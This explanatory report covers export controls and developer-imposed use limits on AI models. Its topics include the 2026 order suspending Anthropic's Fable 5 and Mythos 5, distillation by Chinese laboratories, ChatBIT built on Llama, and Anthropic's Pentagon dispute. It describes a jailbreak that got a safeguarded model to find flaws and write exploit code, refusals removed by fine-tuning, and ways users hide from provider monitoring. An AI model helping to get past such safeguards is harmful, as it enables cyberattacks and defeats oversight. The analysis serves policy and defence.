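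Such averages rest on general benchmarks, and the gap can be wider for particular skills. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. Those models are now out of date, but the open-weight Kimi K3 failed to produce the most serious browser exploits in July 2026, which suggests that the gap in hacking ability remained.

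### Scarce chips against foreign supply

The case for controlling weights rests on how few organisations have the chips to make them. BIS could therefore have licensed a handful of companies whose names and data centres it mostly knew. Those companies also have commercial reasons to protect their weights, so the government would have been asking them to strengthen protections they already had.

The main argument against controlling model weights is foreign availability. Open-weight models are now substitutes for American AI, as foreign encryption products were for American software in the 1990s. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted part of this argument when it wrote that controls on models behind the frontier would be ineffective. If Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, keeping an American model from a Chinese company delays its access to an equivalent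 by roughly that long. The delay is shorter if a rival uses distillation, training its own model on the answers of a hosted one.

Both arguments can be right, but about different models. A seven-month delay matters little for a model that drafts e-mails, but it may matter a good deal for one that finds serious flaws in browsers, because software makers can use the time to fix the flaws. A control would therefore have been easier to defend if it had covered models with measured dangerous abilities, although officials would have had to test each model to know whether the control applied.

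The rule was also poorly suited to preventing theft and leaks, the most likely ways of losing weights. Thieves and leakers would have ignored the list of favoured countries, and developers were not eager to sell their best weights to Chinese companies. The worldwide licence requirement mostly affected lawful transfers to companies in places such as India and Brazil. BIS could have imposed the security conditions on exports without presuming that those companies should be refused.

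### The controls on weights that remain

Since the repeal of 4E091, no entry on the Commerce Control List specifically covers the weights of general-purpose AI models. Most such weights are probably EAR99, although BIS has not published a general classification. A developer can therefore usually send them to an ordinary commercial customer in Brazil without a licence.

Other controls still apply to unpublished weights that are subject to the EAR. A developer needs a licence to send them to a buyer on the Entity List, to a listed country's military-intelligence body, or for use in a foreign missile programme. Embargoes on countries such as Iran also apply. Weights specially designed for a military system may be technical data or software under the ITAR. A US person may also need a licence to help a foreign intelligence service train its own models.

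The government also still controls many of the chips needed to produce weights, and since November 2026 it has controlled some rentals of those chips. BIS can also send a single developer an is-informed letter. It used that power in June 2026 for two Anthropic models, whose weights the company had no plans to export.

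## The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5: is using a hosted model an export?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before it let any foreign person use two of its AI models. Customers sent questions to a hosted model and received answers, but not the model's weights. This was much like using other cloud software, which BIS had long advised was not an export. The department lifted the order 18 days later, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

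### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released its first Mythos model in April 2026. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so the company gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to repair their own code. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that this programme, Project Glasswing, began with 12 American firms and then added about 40 more. The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. According to a *Washington Post* report cited there, Anthropic then added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The *Post* reported that this damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the NSA wanted emergency export controls even before the next launch.

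That launch came on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for potentially harmful hacking work. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic set the classifiers to also refuse many harmless requests.

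Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Its researchers prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other developers.

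### What each side says happened on 12 June

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, gave the government's account in a post on X. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that officials warned Anthropic about the jailbreak, that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration then "reluctantly" imposed the control. An official told Fox Business that the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

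A source at Anthropic told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A source close to the company told Fox Business that there was no retreat, and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. Both accounts may be partly true, because a company can decline to withdraw a product within 90 minutes and still be willing to fix it.

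The two sides also disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic says it later gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all of them produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but its view has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who had advised the US delegation on the Wassenaar intrusion-software rules, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

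Press reports differ on how many companies found the problem. According to Fox Business, Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Axios reports only that at least five other companies called officials, and those companies may not have found a jailbreak themselves. Anthropic understood that the government had received just one jailbreak.

Suspected Chinese access is another possible reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says the White House did not raise this in their talks about the jailbreak. If the report is right, the suspected access would explain the order's legal basis, which concerned foreign military intelligence, better than the Amazon finding does.

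Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company tried to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied that this dispute had influenced the order.

### From the shutdown to the return of access

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter required a licence for any destination and for any "foreign person" wherever located, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

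The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Albergotti writes that it limited the models to US citizens, but permanent residents are not foreign persons under the EAR, so the order did not bar them either. Anthropic cut everyone off because it had no reliable way to check nationality. An internet address may show that a user is in Ohio, but not whether that user is a Canadian on a temporary visa or a green card holder. Anthropic would have needed passports or immigration papers from a very large number of people. For business accounts, it would also have needed to know which employee was using the model.

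On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to drop the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. It did not cover Fable 5, so for a few days the government allowed some use of Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Officials knew who the Mythos users were, which helps explain the difference.

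The department lifted the order on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public, outside places such as China that Anthropic excludes | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Selected American organisations |
| 1 July | General public again | Selected American organisations, with others under discussion |

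Reports that Anthropic had brought the models back earlier with nationality checks were almost certainly wrong. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that Fable 5 had returned with such checks on 18 June, then corrected itself and said both models were still offline on 22 June. Another Tech Jacks Solutions page repeats the claim of an early return. Anthropic's own timeline contradicts that claim, because the company said on 30 June that Fable 5 would return to users globally, and it mentioned no nationality check.

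### Fast, but aimed at almost everyone

The order took effect within five hours of the letter. The State Department's 2013 letter about the Liberator gun files also got a quick response, but copies remained on other websites. Because Anthropic controlled the service, it could stop all further use and easily restore access once the government changed its mind.

Officials acted a day after Jassy's call, which left little time to check their facts. Anthropic and the government then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic says that researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the original and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, officials could have learned before the shutdown that the original safeguards were better than they feared.

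The order was imprecise. It cut off Americans and allies to keep the models from a few hostile intelligence services, and it did not restrict other models that could apparently do the same tasks. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model that week to take over a machine with ransomware. An official told Axios that no other model was as dangerous as Mythos. That may have been true of Mythos at full strength, but Anthropic's point was about the tasks in the Amazon report.

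Anthropic got very little notice, and its customers got none. An is-informed letter is confidential, so other companies could not read the terms until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality, which are expensive to build for a rule that might never apply to them.

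The order also harmed some of the people it was supposed to help. Axios reports that losing the models weakened the cyber defences of American allies. Anthropic's foreign staff lost access while the company was trying to fix the problem. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to build its own AI.

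*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) collected early reactions to the order. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that many Chinese-born researchers would leave American laboratories. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, found it absurd to approve sales of advanced chips to China while keeping Britons away from American models. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition. He has a point, since Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, but that claim was about the model without Fable's safeguards.

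### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that specified exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence end use or end user in countries such as China and Russia.

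The first ground raises a question of procedure. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, ECRA requires before it identifies an emerging technology (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether it had tested all comparable models against the same standard. A power to set interim controls would be of little use if officials always had to wait for public comments, but without any such process, little stops them from singling out one company.

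The order's reach is hard to justify on the second ground. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to the claim of a risk from foreign military intelligence, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide on that basis. Commerce could have argued that a Chinese agency might use an account in Britain or Canada, much as a Chinese university once bought Cadence's software under an alias. But the agency could also use an account opened by an American, and the order did not restrict those.

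Both provisions concern when an export needs a licence, but neither settles whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export. The answer may depend on whether the control applies to the model's weights, certain answers it gives, or any use of it. The table shows which activities would need a licence in each case if an order applied to all foreign persons.

| Activity | Weights controlled | Certain answers controlled | All access controlled |
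|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer at Anthropic works directly with the weights | Licence | No licence | Licence |
| A customer in Germany gets instructions for developing a controlled hacking tool | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| A customer in Germany gets a recipe for soup | No licence | No licence | Licence |

The June order, as Anthropic and the press understood it, matched the last column.

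### Weights as technology

Law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that model weights fit export control law best because they are the technology itself. He wrote the article for Lawfare on 15 June, the day before the letter became public, and called the government's authority plausible and the facts murky.

A control on weights would have little effect on customers, who never receive them. It would mostly affect Anthropic employees who handle the weights and are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein points out that these employees might include the researchers needed to fix the problem, and that a lasting control would make it harder for American companies to hire foreigners. Even these employees might not need a licence if officials treated weights as object code.

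Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights. Mayer Brown thinks this would be the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but has done so since at least 1996, long before anyone had AI models of this kind in mind. The definition also requires that the technology be needed to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not identify one.

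*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, suggests that Anthropic could plausibly rely on the EAR's exclusion for published software. That argument looks weak for the model's weights, because although the public could use Fable 5, nobody outside a few companies could obtain the weights, let alone pass them on without restriction.

### Answers as technology

Rozenshtein's second possibility is that some of a model's answers are technology. If Fable 5 generated instructions for developing intrusion software that gets past a particular defence every time, those instructions could fall under the control on technology for such software, just as a researcher's notes could. There would be no doubt about the release, because the answer reaches the user.

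This theory fits the government's worry about cyberattacks, but it covers only a small share of the models' answers. Most answers have nothing to do with a controlled item. Others repeat published information, or help a software maker fix a flaw, which the intrusion-software rules exempt. Under this theory, a blanket ban would make sense only as a precaution, if the safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein sees the reliability of the safeguards as the factual question on which the two sides disagreed.

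The Harvard essay also objects that Lutnick did not mention particular answers or say which controlled items they might help someone make. It adds that users have at most potential access to an answer the model has not yet produced, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

### Access as a release

The broadest theory is that using the model is an export. In its 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, because a brief look may not reveal the underlying technology. Someone who logs in to Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

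BIS's three advisory opinions on cloud computing, which were still on its website in June, suggest that using a hosted model is not an export. Mayer Brown also reads the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked power over remote use.

The government's best reply is that a Chinese laboratory can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without receiving the weights. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other laboratories of doing this. On that view, regulators who look only at whether the weights have moved overlook what the foreign user gains.

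The Harvard essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code. A skilled engineer can, with much effort, work back from object code to something like the source code, but the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. The essay argues that if that possibility doesn't count as a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't either. The comparison works less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. However, object code is a working program, and Anthropic sends those users only the model's replies.

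The order is also hard to justify by the risk of distillation, because copying a model's abilities takes a very large number of queries. A person who asks one question about tax law extracts nothing useful for copying the model, yet the order treated that person the same as someone running a million systematic queries. Commerce could have targeted bulk querying or required Anthropic to monitor for it.

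Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, so another law might have served the government better. But the emergency powers behind those sanctions cannot be used to control "informational materials", and Treasury has no close equivalent of an is-informed letter. ECCN 4E091, the unenforced control list entry for model weights, would not have helped either, because it did not restrict online use.

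Of the three theories, control of the weights has the firmest legal basis but is the least relevant to what Anthropic's customers were doing. The order depended on the theory that BIS's past statements support least.

### The Legion suit

Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and stop Commerce from enforcing it. It mainly argued that the order exceeded the powers Congress had given the department, because neither ECRA nor the EAR's definition of export treats access to a hosted model as a release. Focusing on that argument was sensible because ECRA limits other kinds of challenge.

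Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. The emergency powers statute protects such materials, but Lutnick had relied on ECRA, which has no such limit, and this weakened the argument. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because of the First Amendment. But courts have disagreed about when even source code counts as speech, so the claim about statutory powers was probably stronger than the First Amendment claim.

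Legion withdrew the suit before any judge ruled on it. The government had lifted the order a week after the suit began, leaving little for a court to cancel. As in Bernstein's case, officials changed their position before an appeals court could settle the law. Neither Commerce nor the next company to receive such a letter will have a judgment to rely on.

### Voluntary terms, with the letter in reserve

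Sobhan reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them. It also began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would consider how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes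 possible, and how easy it is to use and to find. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the Amazon technique would score low on how much it adds to existing tools.

Anthropic also continued to consult the government about which partners could have Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence. OpenAI did something similar, though no one has reported that it received a letter. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes these partners as government-approved. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean that the government approved them or was merely notified. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not consider this process quite optimal.

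Staged release of this kind follows an executive order Trump signed on 2 June. The order invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Participation is voluntary and, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, the order deliberately avoids a licensing system. But an official told Axios after the shutdown that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. A person familiar with the events called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". No similar letter to another developer appears to have become public, but such letters are confidential, so others may have been sent.

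The voluntary system is faster than rulemaking and less disruptive than the June order, since a company can restrict a model before customers depend on it. But developers have to guess what would make officials send another letter. Hoefer warns that a series of such decisions can come to work like an unwritten rule. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. Amodei had himself argued days before the order that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step: BIS could publish a temporary entry on the control list, like the one it used for satellite-image software in 2020, so that every developer would know which technical features concern the government.

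## Use limits on downloaded weights and hosted models

AI developers set many of the limits on who may use their models, and for what, without a government order. Meta publishes model weights under a licence, which here means a private contract with the user, not an export permit. When Anthropic hosts a model, customers agree to its terms of service, and the company can also refuse a request or close an account. Once someone has downloaded Meta's weights, Meta can rely only on the contract to enforce its limits.

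### A Chinese military tool built on Llama

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a paper by six Chinese researchers who turned Meta's Llama into a military tool called ChatBIT. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and answer questions. They also wanted to explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. They did not say whether anyone had put it into service, and Reuters could not confirm what it could do.

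The paper's test results are weak evidence of military value. According to Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, on scores that compare an answer's wording with a reference text. Fine-tuning on similar text can raise such scores even if an intelligence officer could not rely on the answers.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that developers use to train most models. Her comparison mixes two stages of training. Training on trillions of tokens gives a model its general abilities, and Meta had already paid for that stage. Fine-tuning takes far less data, and Vicuna's developers used about 70,000 conversations for it.

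Fine-tuning can also take little computing power. One method that Cheung describes, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside a large one. A typical large matrix in a 13-billion-parameter Llama model is 5,120 by 5,120, or about 26 million values. Two added matrices of 5,120 by 8 have 81,920 values in total, about 0.3% as many. A small team can fine-tune a model this way on its own chips, where Meta cannot see it.

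Cheung found other Chinese papers that used Llama 2. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used it to plan radar jamming in a simulation and reported that their scores rose by 25–31%. A team at the arms maker NORINCO used it to direct simulated forces. These papers show that military researchers found the model useful for experiments. Cheung's conclusion that such adaptations are improving China's defence capabilities goes further than this evidence.

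### A breach with no practical remedy

Meta's terms prohibited using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and the company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised. It did not announce any action against the researchers.

A lawsuit would have achieved little. The Llama 2 licence lets Meta end a user's rights after a breach and require the user to delete the model. It also gives California courts jurisdiction over disputes, but Meta would have had trouble bringing a Chinese military institute to court there, and a Chinese court would have been unlikely to enforce a California judgment. Meta would also have struggled to prove a financial loss from a model it gave away. Even if the researchers had agreed to delete their copies, Meta could not have checked that they had done so.

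It is unclear whether the researchers ever accepted Meta's terms. Pomfret and Pang write that the researchers used Llama 2 but give the release date of the first LLaMA, and Cheung mixes up the two in a similar way. If the researchers used the first version, they may have downloaded the leaked copy, and people who use leaked or stolen weights usually haven't agreed to any terms.

Export law did not require the researchers to get a licence to download Llama 2, although an American who worked on ChatBIT might have needed one for her services.

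Cheung calls Meta's restrictions "paper tigers" and asks for stronger oversight. Such oversight would be hard after release, since outsiders learned of ChatBIT only because its developers published a paper. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes the same difficulty with the ban on military use in Llama 3's terms (RSIS 2025).

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta said that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The licence barred military applications, so Meta had to make an exception (Fortune, 2024). American defence contractors have legal departments and government customers, so they had good reason to respect the ban. Until Meta made the exception, the ban probably restricted them more than it restricted the Chinese military.

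### What a hosting provider can see

A company that hosts a model has more information about its users than Meta has about people who download Llama, but customers can hide much of it:

| Signal | What it may reveal | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Network location | The country a user connects from | A virtual private network (VPN) or a server in another country |
| Payment | Several accounts with the same payer | A reseller that pays for all its customers |
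| Ownership | A parent company in an excluded country | A shell company or a shareholder acting for someone else |
| Content | Requests about weapons or hacking | Harmless-looking requests, or a private deployment |
| Volume and timing | Automated or coordinated use | Many accounts that each make few requests |

The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that some people in China use a VPN to reach ChatGPT and Claude, although neither is available there. A location check will stop a casual user, but not someone willing to pay a few dollars a month for a VPN.

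In a private deployment, a business runs the model in its own part of a cloud service, under terms that may keep the developer from reading its prompts. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this privacy, but it also protects customers who break the rules, and a provider cannot remove it for them alone without knowing who they are.

Providers can ask users for more information. After the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq (2026). This data would help a provider apply a rule based on nationality, but it would not show whom a user works for.

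### Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership

Anthropic's terms already excluded users in China, but Chinese companies could get access through subsidiaries in other countries. The Decoder cites a *Financial Times* report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were used to get around controls and acquire American technology.

Anthropic's written policy has prohibited this route since September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an excluded country, wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in such countries. A Singapore firm 60% owned by a Beijing company is therefore excluded. If the Beijing company owns 40%, the firm is excluded only if the stake gives it control in some other way, such as through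 special voting rights.

Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that those companies could use Claude to build products for the military. It also wanted to stop them from copying Claude's abilities and competing with American and allied companies. This last reason serves Anthropic's business as well as national security, and a company may consider both when it chooses its customers.

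The November 2026 rule on renting chips uses a similar test but applies only above a threshold, whereas Anthropic's rule applies to any amount of use. A Chinese-owned firm may not use Claude even to draft a few e-mails, but it could rent hundreds of advanced chips abroad without exceeding the government's threshold.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Five months later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and of training their own models on the answers.

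| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main abilities sought | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers | Matching traffic, shared payment methods and data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis and using computers | Data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Data on its requests and infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

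A laboratory can train its model to imitate such answers. It can also have the model attempt a task many times, ask Claude to grade the attempts, and train the model to produce more answers like those with high grades. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude for grading and also asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which gave DeepSeek worked examples to train on.

The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might make in a few weeks. Anthropic says services reselling access spread the traffic over many accounts, mixed it with other customers' requests, and replaced any accounts that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Most individual requests looked harmless. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because many accounts sent variations of the same request, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

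Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still collecting answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it now shares technical signs of such campaigns with other laboratories and cloud companies. It also says it checks applicants more closely for its education, security research and start-up programmes, which account sellers had exploited most.

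Anthropic's evidence comes from its own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. TechInformed reported that the three laboratories had not responded by publication. Fortune (2026) describes a debate over the line between illicit distillation and standard industry practice, and Anthropic accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate method. It objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms, neither of which depended on an export rule.

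Anthropic also claims that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models, but the figures do not establish that. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek would have collected about 150 million, or 0.001% of the 14.8 trillion tokens it reported using to train V3. A small, well-chosen set of answers can still improve particular skills, as fine-tuning shows, and MiniMax would have collected almost 90 times as much as DeepSeek. Anthropic has long supported export controls on chips, so it had an interest in an explanation that made those controls look more effective.

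Anthropic could close the accounts without going to court, but it is no more able than Meta to make a company in China delete what it has already collected.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

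On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had switched off certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the company had reviewed its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and had not opened the customer's files. The records supported parts of the press report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands.

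Microsoft had hosted the data but apparently learned of this use from journalists. To look for such uses itself, it would have had to break its promise not to read customers' files, a promise its other customers also rely on. Earlier that year, it had reported finding no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

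The withdrawal ended the unit's use of those services but did not recover the recordings. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the August report.

US export law did not require Microsoft to act, because section 744.6 does not restrict support for Israeli military intelligence. A company's own terms can therefore restrict uses that its government allows.

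### Licence conditions, contract terms and technical control

The US government can attach conditions to an export licence, such as a ban on resale or a requirement to screen customers. A developer can put the same limits in a contract and, if it also hosts the model, build some of them into the software.

| | Export licence condition | Contract term | Technical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | The government | The developer or cloud company | Whoever runs the service |
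| Whom it restricts | The exporter, and recipients told of the condition | Customers who agreed to it | Everyone who uses the service |
| How breaches come to light | Inspections, disclosures and informants | Account records, press reports and disclosures | Logs and automatic filters |
| Penalty or response | Fines, prison or loss of export rights | Termination or a lawsuit | A refused request or a closed account |
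| Effect once the user has the weights | Continues, but officials can rarely check | Continues, but the developer can rarely check | Ends, except for refusals trained into the model |

Breaking a licence condition carries the heaviest penalties, but BIS can impose conditions only where it requires a licence. Most ordinary customers can receive general-purpose model weights without a licence. The 2004 audit of deemed exports also found that BIS had been slow to check compliance with licence conditions.

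A contract can restrict almost any use, including uses that no government restricts. It works best against customers who have assets and a reputation to lose and are subject to the same courts as the developer. Technical controls also work against anonymous users, but a filter is applied to the text of a request, which often does not show who sent it or why. Filters can block requests for working attack code more easily than requests to summarise reports on foreign ships, which might come from a journalist or a navy.

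Refusals that a developer trains into a model are part of its weights, so they remain when someone downloads the file. A user who has the weights can usually remove the refusals by further fine-tuning, while someone with only an account on a hosted model cannot remove them but can sometimes get around them with jailbreaks.

Contract terms, account controls and export licence conditions work better together. A contract that forbids resale justifies closing a reseller's account, and the account records can help the government prove that an exporter broke a licence condition. But a developer that relies on its own terms also makes policy on who gets a powerful technology, and a customer who loses access may have no way to appeal. This led to a public dispute between a developer and the Pentagon.

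### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the terms for military users, which were looser than the public ones. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

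In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. It kept the one on killing without human control because it thought Claude was not reliable enough, and the one on surveillance because it thought the law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply the model. Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Judge Rita Lin observed that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

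Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes:

- On 27 August Lin ruled mainly for Anthropic in California. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. MeriTalk reports that she permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.
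- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's separate action under the second statute, by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that this law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, whatever the motive. Training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough.

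The September ruling did not overturn Lin's. According to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), it lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but does not bar it from the rest of the government. The judges disagree about the result partly because the statutes differ and partly because they read the facts differently. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while Katsas saw a contract dispute.

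Judge Karen Henderson dissented from Katsas's opinion. She thought that "manipulate" should mean hostile or deceptive conduct, as the words around it do, and warned that the government could otherwise exclude any contractor that enforced terms the government disliked. National Law Review adds that the majority's reading might cover a software company simply because it can cut off customers who do not pay. If so, the technical control that lets a developer enforce its limits could also disqualify it from defence work.

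On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

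### Networks the developer cannot monitor

The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, but by August the government no longer disputed that the company lacked such access. Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. The software scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

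Much of this follows from keeping a network secret and isolated. A defence ministry will not send its prompts to a private company for review, and a connection that lets the developer switch off the model could also help an enemy attack it.

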